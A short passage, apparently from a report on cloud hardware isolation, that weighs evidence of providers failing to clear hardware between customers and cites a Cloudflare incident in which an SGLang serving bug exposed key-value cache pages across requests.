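This is the strongest recent evidence that a large commercial provider has failed to clear hardware between customers, but it concerns disks on a general container service. A case from October is more relevant to GPU memory. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) reports that a configuration mismatch triggered a bug in SGLang, a program for serving language models, which exposed pages of the key-value cache to other requests. The driver's clearing wouldn't normally prevent such a leak, because the leak happens inside a single server program.
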